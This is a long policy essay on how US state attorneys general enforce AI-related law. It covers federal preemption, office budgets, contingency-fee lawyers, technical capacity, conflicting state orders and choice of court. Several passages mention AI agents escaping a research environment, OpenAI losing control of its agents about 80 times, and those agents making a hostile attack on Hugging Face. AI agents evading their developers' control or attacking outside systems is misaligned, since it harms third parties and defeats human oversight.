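In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. They argued that states need to respond quickly to new harms, such as AI scams and chatbots that endanger children, and that Congress should not remove state protections without replacing them with adequate federal ones. The attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, but the record supports their argument about speed, since states have already sued over chatbots and Congress has not passed a general AI safety law.

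Congressional negotiators left the ban out of the final defense bill, and Trump issued his order a few days later. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a single national standard. In June a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that offered both AI safety advocates and the states' critics something they wanted. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

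The proposals differ in which state laws they would reach:

| State law | 2025 House moratorium | White House plan in the 2025 order | June 2026 House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Blocked for ten years | Likely preempted | Probably blocked for three years |
| Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions | Blocked for ten years | Likely preempted | Mostly spared, because it regulates use |
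| Chatbot rules protecting children | Mostly blocked | Spared | Mostly spared |
| UDAP laws | Spared if they treat AI like other products | Not the target | Not the target |

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the House draft would replace some of what it took away. Its three-year ban would also be easier to reverse than the moratorium's ten-year one. But three years is a long time in AI development, and if a federal agency enforced the new duties weakly, state attorneys general could not use state safety statutes to make up for it.

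### Why general consumer law is safer

AI-specific statutes are the state powers most at risk under every version of preemption, because Congress can describe them in a sentence without affecting other industries. A bill that also stopped states from using their unfair and deceptive practices (UDAP) laws against AI companies would be harder to defend politically, because it would give those companies an immunity that car dealers and banks do not have.

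A company can challenge a new statute in court before anyone accuses it of breaking the law. xAI sued 82 days before the Colorado act was due to take effect, and could present the judge with hypothetical cases chosen to make the act look unreasonable. A UDAP law has been in force for decades and does not mention AI, so a developer normally has to wait until a state sues, and the argument is then about what the developer did and told its customers. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on these laws, and Zweifel-Keegan's October column described the suits as evidence of a new willingness to move quickly against AI developers.

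General law can still conflict with a federal rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under ordinary state injury law because her car had no airbag. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because a federal safety standard had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. If Congress set rules for testing frontier models, OpenAI could make a similar argument against an order requiring different tests in California. The argument would be much weaker against a claim that OpenAI had lied about the tests it ran.

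## Staff, money and technical skill in state offices

A state needs lawyers, money and technical experts to enforce whatever laws survive preemption. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers below the attorney general. That is only a rough guide to scale, because others may be working on the case and eight lawyers can run a large lawsuit. State offices together probably have enough lawyers for several big AI cases at once. They have far fewer people who can examine an AI model, and frontier safety work needs some things that only the federal government can provide.

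### Budgets

An attorney general's total budget is a poor guide to what the office spends on consumer protection, because it has many other duties. For 2026–27, California's governor proposed $1.3 billion for the attorney general's office, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). A little more than half, over $650 million, would go to the legal division, and the rest to law enforcement and to databases such as criminal records. The FTC asked Congress for about $384 million and 1,100 staff for fiscal 2026. But the FTC spends its money on consumer protection and competition, while many of the California office's lawyers defend state agencies or handle criminal appeals.

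Attorneys general in other states have much less money than California's. Illinois, with about a third of California's population, approved $85.7 million for its attorney general's office in fiscal 2026, an increase of 22%, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026). Utah, with about 3.5 million people, added $4.1 million a year to keep lawyers and hire more staff. A single case with several expert witnesses can cost millions of dollars, so Utah would struggle to pay for one alone.

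Some of the new money is for fighting the federal government. In late 2024, California's legislature met in special session to set aside $25 million for that purpose. In the year to June 2025, the attorney general's office spent about $20.4 million and 92,212 hours on work connected with the Trump administration, equal to about 51 people working full time at 1,800 hours a year each. California also leads or co-leads 32 of the 70 state cases involving the administration that Gibson Dunn reviewed, more than any other state. Its office therefore has both the most AI work and the most work competing with it.

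In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic a matter of "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). A large office can reassign staff when its priorities change in this way, but an office with three consumer lawyers has few people to move.

### Federal lawyers move to the states

Thousands of lawyers have left federal agencies since January 2025. Many joined Democratic attorneys general or advocacy groups that are suing the administration, according to New York Times reporting cited by Gibson Dunn. The law firm Troutman (2026) also describes state offices hiring former DOJ and FTC staff.

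Antitrust offices have been especially active. Elizabeth Maxeiner, who heads the Illinois attorney general's antitrust bureau, said in March 2026 that a perceived drop in federal merger enforcement had sped up state hiring, according to DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026). Eichelberger (2026) reported that California's attorney general asked in May for 16 temporary antitrust posts, rising to 34 the next year and falling to 23 by 2029–30.

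Former officials are also helping choose cases. In December 2025 the Democratic Attorneys General Association, a party organization, hired Rohit Chopra, the former CFPB director, to lead a group that recommends consumer cases to its members (Morris and Tilley 2026, *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance*). He has since moved to California's new consumer agency.

These moves preserve skills that the public would otherwise have lost. A lawyer who has spent ten years at the FTC knows which documents to ask for and how companies avoid handing them over. But the lawyer has to leave confidential federal files behind, and usually knows more about litigation than about machine learning. The new staff are also moving mainly into Democratic offices, according to the Times, while eight of the nine attorneys general who sued OpenAI over ChatGPT are Republicans.

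### A census of state consumer cases

The best evidence on how states use their staff comes from Cox, Widman and Totten's *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (2018). They tried to collect every UDAP case that a state or federal enforcer resolved in 2014, in court or by settlement. They sent public records requests to all the attorneys general and five state consumer agencies, and every office answered. They recorded 147 pieces of information about each case's allegations and result.

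Of the 798 cases in the study, single states brought 671, the FTC or the CFPB brought 104 alone, and groups of enforcers brought the other 23. Most of the states' targets were small. The median business in a state case had five employees and $460,000 in yearly revenue. Only 7% of the states' cases included a company with more than 400 employees or more than about $166 million in revenue.

The states and the FTC lost one of the 32 cases that a judge, jury or hearing officer decided. That record is weak evidence of how they would fare against OpenAI, because many of the states' opponents could hardly afford a lawyer, and the states won 104 cases by default.

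Cox and colleagues sorted the states into seven groups, with four states left over:

| Group | States | Usual approach | Money won | Median per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcers | 9 | Few or no cases | $0.1 million | $12,951 |
| Low-volume | 9 | Two to five cases | $2.2 million | $25,000 |
| Low-volume plus | 4 | Few cases, one of them large | $37.7 million | $60,000 |
| Outsourcers | 5 | Few cases against very large companies, mostly through private lawyers | $53.2 million | $2.2 million |
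| Street cops | 6 | Many cases against individuals and tiny firms | $1.2 million | $5,150 |
| Street cops plus | 5 | The same, with some larger targets | $17.1 million | $12,013 |
| Heavies | 9 | Many cases, more of them against large companies | $113.8 million | $50,000 |
| Unclassified | 4 | Mixed | $7.3 million | $60,000 |

The nine "heavies" won almost half of the money, not counting multistate cases and default judgments. They also dominated the committees that run multistate actions, followed by the five "street cops plus". Other states may contribute "nothing more than a signature" to a multistate settlement.

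If only those 14 states can lead a large case, and each acts independently with a 10% probability, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. If all 51 offices in the study could lead one, the chance would be over 99%. The number of signatures on a multistate letter therefore overstates how many separate chances the public has that a state will lead a large case.

Population does not explain the groups very well. Vermont, Iowa and Colorado were heavies, while California finished only two cases, one of which returned $28.4 million to consumers. Kentucky, Tennessee, South Dakota and the District of Columbia finished none, but Kentucky has since sued Character.AI, Tennessee has led a joint letter to AI companies, and the District has sued RealPage. A determined attorney general can evidently change an office's role within a few years.

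The study covers only 2014, so a state with two cases that year might have had five the year before. It also leaves out California's city and district attorneys, who bring many consumer cases. But states were following much the same strategies in 2018, after federal enforcement had weakened, so the 2014 pattern was probably not a fluke.

### Sharing costs and reusing penalties

States stretch their budgets mainly through multistate actions, in which the lead states do most of the work. The National Association of Attorneys General also uses money from earlier settlements to help states pay for expert witnesses. Its lawyers can act for many offices at once, as one did in the Character.AI bankruptcy.

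Penalties from old cases can also pay for new ones. The penalties California collects under its UDAP law go into an Unfair Competition Law Fund, and the governor proposed using the fund to pay staff to enforce two new laws, one on labels for AI-generated content and one on warnings for social media. This lets the office grow without a tax increase. But the income is unpredictable, and an office that depends on penalties has a reason to prefer cases that bring large penalties over cases that would make products safer.

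### Private firms that take a share

A state can also hire a private law firm for a contingency fee, which is a share of any money the case recovers. The firm usually pays the costs itself and gets nothing if the state loses. States hired firms this way against the tobacco companies in the 1990s, and arbitrators later awarded the lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas about $8.2 billion. States may also bring in private trial lawyers when they need help quickly, as in the Live Nation trial, though not every outside lawyer works for a share.

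The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that contingency-fee lawyers often persuade states to sue over conduct that regulators already police, and to seek penalties out of proportion to the harm. The Institute, which represents the businesses that states sue, concedes that these cases are the exception but says they are becoming more common. In 2014 they were rare. Cox and colleagues could identify outside lawyers in only ten of the 671 state cases.

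Their data support one of the critics' concerns. States won an order about the company's future conduct in only three of twelve cases (the ten with outside lawyers and two similar ones from South Carolina), compared with about 96% of all state cases. Twelve cases are a small sample, and states may hire private firms mostly for cases about conduct that has already stopped. Even so, the fee would lead one to expect this result.

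Florida's fee limits show how strong the incentive can be. A private firm may receive at most:

- 25% of the first $10 million recovered;
- 20% of the next $5 million;
- 15% of the next $5 million;
- 10% of the next $5 million;
- 5% of anything above $25 million, with a total cap of $50 million.

Suppose an AI company offers to settle for $100 million and no changes to its testing, or for $20 million and an independent monitor in its laboratory. At those rates, the law firm could earn up to $8.5 million from the first offer and $4.25 million from the second. If the company offered only the monitor, the law firm would earn nothing, even though the monitor might well be the safest option for the public.

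Defenders of contingency fees reply that without them there would often be no case. A small state can't risk millions of dollars on a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies, but a private firm can spread that risk over many cases. Government lawyers can also keep control of the litigation. In 2010 the California Supreme Court let cities and counties use contingency-fee lawyers in the lead paint case, as long as public lawyers made the important decisions, including whether to settle.

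Giving a public lawyer the final say over a private firm works well in cases about money that consumers have already lost. It works less well in frontier safety cases, where the most valuable result is usually an order about future testing, because the public lawyer still depends on the firm for advice and much of the work. In these cases, a state would do better to pay the firm by the hour or a fixed fee, even though the state would then bear the cost of losing.

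### California's AI program and its counterparts

California has gone furthest in building technical expertise. In November 2025, Hirst and Hossain reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026, he said his office was increasing its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

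SB 69, a bill from the year before, gives an idea of what a full program would cost. It would have required the attorney general to recruit or train legal and technical staff in AI and to work with universities and outside experts. The attorney general's office estimated that it would need 28 posts and $7 million a year, and said it could not carry out the bill without new money, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The bill died in that committee, according to *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney, Jerry), Artificial Intelligence Program*, a page by CARB, the state's air-quality agency.

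The governor's 2026–27 budget instead proposed smaller teams for particular laws:

| Law | New posts | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on frontier developers | 8 | $2.2 million |
| AB 853, on labels for AI-generated content | 4 | $1.2 million |
| AB 56, on social media warnings | 2 | $0.6 million |

That makes 14 posts, half the number in the SB 69 estimate. The SB 53 team would have to enforce the law, review whistleblowers' complaints and write a yearly report. The attorney general's office said, when it asked for the AB 853 staff, that it lacked the legal and technical resources to judge AI companies' disclosures and investigate deceptive practices on the scale the law requires.

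The SB 53 request includes $250,000 for outside technical consultants. For the social media law, the office expects to pay experts $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, $250,000 would buy 250 to 500 hours. If the consultants spent all those hours on the 80 or so occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents, they would have about three to six hours for each. That might be enough to sort the serious incidents from the trivial ones, but not to reconstruct a complicated one.

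Other states have parts of such a program. New York's attorney general has a bureau for internet and technology cases and a research department that employs data scientists. Texas set up a privacy team within its consumer protection division in 2024. These units are well suited to analyzing a company's data or finding a misleading claim, but testing whether an AI agent can escape from a research environment takes different skills.

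In November 2025, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah started a bipartisan AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. A task force like this can teach officials how the technology works and warn them about new problems. But the companies choose what to tell officials, and a state would be unwise to rely on a company's engineers for advice on whether to sue that company.

Keeping experts may be as hard as hiring them. AI companies pay far more than state governments, and a new attorney general can cut a predecessor's program. Troutman lists 2026 attorney general elections in 30 states and the District of Columbia.

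### What frontier safety work requires

Checking the safety of a frontier model requires four things that litigation offices rarely have:

| Need | Can a state buy it? | Can a state borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Yes, if it can get access to the model | Yes, from universities and nonprofit evaluators |
| Secure facilities | Yes, but at high cost for occasional use | Yes, from the developer or under a court's rules |
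| Classified information | No | Only if a federal agency agrees |
| Continuous monitoring | Not without a large permanent staff | Yes, from an auditor that the developer pays |

To reproduce an incident, a tester needs the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguard settings. The tester also has to run the test many times, because an AI agent may behave differently each time. If an agent tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A state can pay a contractor to do the testing, but the developer controls the model, so the state would probably need a court order if the developer didn't consent.

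California might eventually share the cost of testing with other agencies. A bill described by CalMatters would require the state's Government Operations Agency to take steps by 2028 toward selecting and regulating independent verification organizations. An attorney general could use their findings as evidence. The state would have to make sure these organizations did not get most of their income from the developers they checked.

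Most state offices are not equipped to store model weights, which are valuable to thieves, or detailed records of cyberattacks, which can help someone repeat them. They may not have to. In software disputes, a judge can order the company to put its code on a computer with no internet connection, where the other side's experts examine it under supervision. The same arrangement could work for an AI model, though the experts would need much more computing power.

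No state can buy the classified knowledge that the National Security Agency uses to test models. Some state officials hold federal security clearances, mostly for counterterrorism work, but a clearance does not entitle them to see a particular file. The federal agency decides whether to share it, and might refuse if the administration supports the company in the case. States are therefore least able to replace federal experts in the areas where a model could do the most damage.

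A state team of eight could not monitor several companies' AI agents day and night. The state could instead require the developer to pay for an independent monitor who reports to the attorney general, much as Meta must now pay for an auditor. But a state normally gets such a monitor only by winning or settling a case, and no state had one at OpenAI in June 2026, when the company's staff first noticed suspicious activity by its agents.

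## Conflicting state demands and the choice of court

As more state offices become able to investigate AI companies, more of them will investigate the same ones. Critics call the result fragmentation, a word that covers three separate problems:

1. State laws impose different duties, and a company that sells nationwide has to learn and meet them all.
2. Attorneys general looking into the same conduct want different changes, even when their laws are nearly identical.
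3. Several states fine a company for one harm.

Attorneys general can do a lot about the second and third problems by working together. The first is mostly up to legislatures and Congress.

### What the cost estimates measure

Most estimates of compliance costs measure the cost of regulation in general, not the cost of having different rules in different states. The largest comes from two U.S. Chamber of Commerce officials, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who warn of up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030. They took a think tank's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI act would lower the state's productivity by 1%, applied the same drop to the whole country, and ran it through an economic model. The result would be the same if Congress had copied Colorado's act into federal law, so it does not measure the cost of differing state rules. Colorado has also since repealed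 the act.

Another often cited figure is 17%. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) instead says compliance adds up to 17% to development costs. The two claims differ, because a 17.22% share of the total would add about 21% to the other costs. Both figures are for a single law, the EU's AI Act.

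Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on assumptions, as California's official estimate for its privacy rules illustrates. Rinehart (2025) explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the state's economists assumed a risk assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year, at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would need one, so they calculated the cost for a quarter, half and all of them and averaged the results to get $207 million. If every business needed one, the total would be $354 million, and if they all hired consultants at $148 an hour, it would be more than $900 million. Rinehart also asked three chatbots for estimates, and two suggested 400 to 580 hours per business. But the chatbots had no records from real businesses, so their answers are weak evidence that the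 official figure is too low.

The closest thing to a measurement of duplicated work comes from Canada. *SCITUS* (2026) reports data from 15 organizations, ten of them public bodies. Assessing one AI system separately for four jurisdictions took 192 to 256 hours, and 60% to 70% of the resulting documents overlapped. If each assessment takes 56 hours and 65% of that work is the same every time, doing the shared part once would cut the total from 224 hours to about 115, or roughly in half. The sample is small, and the paper proposes a unified framework, which looks better if separate assessments take longer. Still, the estimate is plausible, and the extra 109 hours per system would be a nuisance for a start-up but trivial for OpenAI.

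That difference is the basis of a common complaint. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state while start-ups cannot. Legislatures can address much of this by exempting smaller companies. Colorado's 2024 act excused businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global, and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint is therefore stronger against state laws on hiring or lending software, which many small companies use, than against laws on frontier models.

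### When a company can obey both states

A company can resolve many differences between state orders by following the stricter rule. Suppose a court in one state orders a developer to report every escape by its AI agents within five days and to keep the logs for a year, while a court in a second state orders it to report within three days and keep the logs for two years. The developer can obey both orders with one set of procedures if it reports to both states within three days and keeps the logs for two years.

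Now suppose the first court orders the developer to destroy every copy of the escaped model because it is too dangerous to keep, while the judge in the second state, which is still preparing for trial, orders the developer to preserve it so that experts can test it. The developer can't obey both orders. Neither is stricter than the other, and treating residents of the two states differently wouldn't help. The developer would have to ask one judge to change an order, perhaps so that the second court could hold the only copy on a computer with no internet connection.

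It seems rare that a company cannot meet one government's demands without violating another's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reports that about 20 state privacy laws are in force and that national companies often follow California's, although the laws define some terms differently. The states' demand that Live Nation sell Ticketmaster goes further than the DOJ's settlement, but Live Nation could sell it without violating the settlement, which allows the company to keep Ticketmaster but does not require it to.

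Hiring software is a harder case. New York City requires companies to measure how often the software selects people from each demographic group, while Colorado's 2024 act required impact assessments without naming a measure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that such rules may push companies toward incompatible definitions of fairness. A company can satisfy rules that only require measurement by reporting several numbers. It would face a conflict if two states required equal results across groups on different measures that cannot both be equalized.

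### The Widman and Cox study

The best-known evidence on whether states and federal agencies clash is *State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority* (Widman and Cox, 2011). Widman and Cox examined how attorneys general had used sixteen federal consumer protection laws that states can also enforce, sorting the cases by whether one state or several sued and whether a federal agency took part. States used these powers sparingly and cooperated closely with the agencies. Widman and Cox concluded that fears of excessive or inconsistent state enforcement had "not been realized in actual practice", as Cox and colleagues later quoted them.

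A later count supports the same conclusion. *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool* (Chopra and Frotman 2025) found about fifty state actions under the Dodd-Frank Act, compared with about 350 by the CFPB between 2011 and January 2024. Attorneys general of both parties brought the state actions. Chopra was the CFPB's director at the time and Frotman its general counsel, so they had an interest in showing that the arrangement worked, but the low count makes it hard to argue that states brought too many cases.

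These findings offer less reassurance about AI than about past enforcement. A state and an agency enforcing the same federal statute at least start from the same text, but most AI cases rely on state law. The federal agencies that Widman and Cox studied also mostly wanted help with enforcement, while current disagreements are often about whether anyone should enforce at all. States rarely used the sixteen laws, so there were few chances for conflict.

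States can demand different things from the same company, as Florida's refusal to join the Meta settlement shows. The nine states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are in nine different courts, so each judge could order a different set of safeguards. Cox and colleagues saw the variety among state offices as useful, but noted that broad standards such as "unfair" make enforcement less predictable when many offices apply them.

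### One harm, several penalties

Google's payments over location tracking show why repeated penalties are hard to judge. Arizona settled with the company for $85 million in October 2022, forty other states for $391.5 million the next month, and California for $93 million in 2023. Texas obtained $1.375 billion in 2025, but according to Hudson Cook's *State Watch Consumer Protection Enforcement Update*, its case also covered private browsing and biometric data.

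Each state sued over its own residents, so Google did not pay twice for the same people. But California received about $2.40 per resident and Texas about $44, and the additional claims in Texas probably explain only part of the gap. A company in Google's position cannot easily predict what a violation will cost, so the penalties are a less useful guide to how much it should spend on compliance.

Refunds are easier to resolve because nobody should be repaid twice for one loss. Gibson Dunn reports that New York's attorney general has said she will drop the state's suit against Capital One because of the revised class settlement. The RealPage court applied the same principle when it limited some offices' claims for renters' damages but not their claims for fines.

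An accident at an AI laboratory could lead several states to seek penalties for the same acts. If a judge counted every hostile action against Hugging Face as a violation, OpenAI could owe up to $88 million under California's law alone. If ten states with similar laws brought the same claims, the maximum for that single attack would be $880 million. Each state would have to connect the attack to its own market or residents. But if a judge accepted the connection, there would be no simple way to divide the attack among the states, whereas misled customers can be divided by where they live.

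### The case for one federal standard

A developer trains a frontier model once for all its users, so any California rule on how to train or test it also governs the product people use in Texas, and Texans cannot vote California's officials out. A Cato Institute article summarizes the older scholarly argument that national regulation gives companies consistent rules, suits activities whose effects cross state lines, and makes it easier for the regulator to gather the expertise for difficult scientific questions. All three reasons apply strongly to frontier AI, where the most sensitive tests use classified knowledge.

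A single standard could also make developers more open. A company that may face fifty plaintiffs after reporting an accident has a reason to write as little as possible and have lawyers check every word, whereas one that reports to a single expert agency knows roughly what will happen next. Supporters add that China has one national framework, while American engineers spend time on paperwork that differs from state to state. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills and complained of "fifty states going in fifty different directions".

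In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) replies that most of those bills never became law. Of 276 AI-related state laws passed from 2023 to 2025, only 33 placed specific duties on companies that develop or use AI, and they came from 12 states. Many of the rest funded research, regulated the government's own use of AI or applied existing prohibitions to it. Hayden also finds that states broadly agree on aims such as transparency and safety. The count shows that Sacks's number was a poor measure of the burden. But the burden could still be large, because one demanding law in California can affect developers more than a hundred minor ones.

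Variety also lets states learn from each other. Danielle Citron interviewed attorneys general and their staff and studied records from their offices. In the abstract of her study, reproduced in *There's another sheriff in town*, she calls the offices "laboratories of privacy enforcement" that acted where federal agencies were cautious or constrained by politics. Chatbot cases offer a similar experiment, with Arizona suing over advertising, Florida suing over public nuisance, and Pennsylvania going through its medical licensing board. If one approach fails, the others can continue.

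A single federal standard depends on one administration's willingness to enforce it. Law professor Rachel Barkow, whose work Cox and colleagues discuss, argues that federal agencies are a weak check on each other because they all tend to follow the president's priorities. State attorneys general do not have to follow those priorities. The case for a single standard is strongest on how developers train and test models, and weakest on fraud, since a company needs no special guidance to tell customers the truth in every state. Congress could set one standard for testing without giving federal agencies sole power to enforce it.

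### What unites and divides the parties

Coordination depends on attorneys general being willing to work across party lines. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* finds that attorneys general and some kinds of state lawsuits are fairly polarized. The pattern is not new. Provost (2006), in *The Politics of Consumer Protection*, found that voters' ideology helped explain which states joined multistate consumer cases between 1989 and 1998.

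Gibson Dunn's review of state activity since January 2025 shows how much depends on the subject:

| Issue | Who acts | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| Children's safety online | Both parties | 40 offices backed a Senate bill |
| Pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices for health plans | Both parties | 45 offices supported federal disclosure rules |
| Prediction markets | Both parties | 41 offices defended state gambling laws |
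| Cuts to the CFPB | Democrats | Sued the administration |
| Pricing based on personal data | Democrats | Investigated retailers and a grocery delivery company |
| Corporate diversity programs | Republicans | Warned employers to end them |
| Environmental and social investing | Republicans | Sued firms that advise shareholders how to vote |

The bipartisan issues tend to involve identifiable victims or a threat to the states' own powers. The 40 offices preferred the Senate's child safety bill partly because the House version would preempt state laws. Cooperation is also growing in consumer cases, according to News From The States and to Morris and Tilley.

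Republican and Democratic attorneys general have both sued chatbot companies over harm to children, but they may disagree about bias. A Democratic office might allege that a model is racially biased, while a Republican one might object to the changes made to reduce that bias. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, demanded that four technology companies explain chatbot answers that had ranked President Trump last on fighting antisemitism. States are most likely to make conflicting demands of the same model in disputes like these.

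The parties are less clearly split on frontier safety, but the attorneys general with the most direct powers over it, in California, Delaware and New York, are all Democrats. An administration will find it harder to dismiss their cases as partisan if some Republican attorneys general join them.

### Which court hears the case

Forum shopping means choosing the court most likely to favor you when several could hear a case. An attorney general who enforces a state's consumer law in that state's courts has usually made no such choice, because the legislature assigned those cases there. A state does choose when it picks among several counties, adds a federal claim to use federal court, or joins a coalition suing elsewhere.

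Attorneys general often prefer state court because they see an advantage in appearing before the state's own judges as its chief legal officer (Totten 2013, *Credit Reform and the States*). The Constitution limits this advantage by requiring a connection between the state and the company's conduct, which selling a chatbot to residents normally provides. Federal court also has advantages, including easier subpoenas for witnesses in other states, which is useful when most AI engineers live in California. This matters less than it did in 2013 because nearly every state has since made such subpoenas simpler.

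Companies often try to leave state court through removal, which moves a case to federal court if it could have started there. They may gain a judge who doesn't face election and a wider pool of jurors, and even a failed attempt can delay the case for months. But removing a state's suit usually requires a federal claim. Companies can't rely on the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court also held that a 2005 law on class actions did not allow companies to remove a suit in which Mississippi was the only plaintiff. An attorney general can therefore usually stay in state court by giving up federal claims and relying on state law alone.

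Once cases are in federal court, a panel of judges can send similar ones from around the country to a single judge for pretrial work. Consolidation saves everyone money and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings. It helps the company most when a state has picked a fast or sympathetic court. Texas and other states brought an antitrust case against Google in Texas, and in 2021 the panel moved it to New York, where private plaintiffs were also suing.

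In December 2022, Congress ended the panel's power to move a state's federal antitrust case, giving states an exemption that the DOJ already had. The Google case went back to Texas in 2023. The change lets states keep antitrust cases in the federal court they chose and avoid waiting for private plaintiffs. It does not cover consumer protection claims, and a judge can still transfer an antitrust case to a more convenient district under a different statute.

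States can also choose to sue together. In a case over illegal robocalls, 49 attorneys general filed one complaint in federal court in Arizona, according to Law Commentary's *49 Attorneys General Sue Major Robocall Company*. The Dodd-Frank Act makes joint suits harder because a state can sue under it only in courts within its own borders. Totten suggests parallel suits instead. In 2000, for example, 27 states filed separate cases accusing Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company, of deceptive promotions.

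A company can also choose the court and the timing by suing first, as xAI did in Colorado. It usually has to show a real threat of enforcement, and it must sue early because federal judges generally refuse to interfere once a state's case is under way.

Prediction market companies have shown how well this can work. Gibson Dunn reports that after several states ordered them to stop taking bets on sports, the companies sued, arguing that only a federal agency could regulate them. In April 2026 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one, in a case from New Jersey. By July, similar appeals were pending in three other circuits. A company threatened by many states gets several chances to win, and it can cite an early victory as precedent everywhere else. The states can also benefit if another court disagrees and the Supreme Court sides with them.

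Finally, a company can change its state of incorporation, as Tesla did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package. The new state's law then governs directors' duties and many shareholder suits, so a move mainly benefits directors and controlling shareholders. A move usually needs a shareholder vote, and it does not change the consumer or nuisance law that applies where the company does business, so xAI or OpenAI could not escape California's unfair competition statute by moving. Leaving Delaware could, however, weaken that state's authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, though not California's.

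### Proposals for coordination

One remedy is a lead-state agreement, in which the states choose one or two offices to collect documents and test results for all of them to use. *In Defense of State Enforcement* (Conrad, 2020) argues that coordinated antitrust investigations already cut duplicate requests and reduce the risk of inconsistent policy. For AI, such an agreement would also let states share scarce technical experts. But every state would depend on the lead state, so the others should keep the right to sue if it has not acted by a fixed date, and should get the evidence even if they disagree with its settlement.

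States suing a developer would avoid making conflicting demands if they agreed on shared terms. Even when 40 attorneys general sign 40 separate agreements, as NAAG describes, the text can be the same. The states could agree on one definition of a reportable incident, one independent auditor and one test for whether a safeguard works. A state could add its own terms as long as they did not contradict the shared ones.

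Credit for penalties already paid would address the third problem. If one state collected $40 million for an attack by AI agents, and a second state's law justified $60 million for the same attack, the second state would collect only $20 million. The company would pay $60 million in total instead of $100 million. The credit should equal the money the company has actually paid, so that a $5 million deal with a friendly state would save it only $5 million elsewhere. The credit should not reduce the second state's power to seek an injunction. Since 2018, the DOJ has had a policy of considering what other enforcers have collected, but that policy does not bind the states.

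The most ambitious proposal is a federal minimum standard that states can enforce and exceed. Chopra and Frotman suggest modeling it on the Dodd-Frank Act, which sets national rules, lets attorneys general sue under them, and protects many stronger state consumer laws from preemption. Hayden points to a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would also let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

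A federal minimum would give every state, including those that have passed no AI laws, the same basic rules to enforce. Companies that want one rulebook would still object, because states could go further. Congress could reduce that objection by standardizing technical details, such as the format and deadline of incident reports, while leaving states free to demand more safety. Most of the duplicated work in the Canadian study came from technical requirements of this kind.
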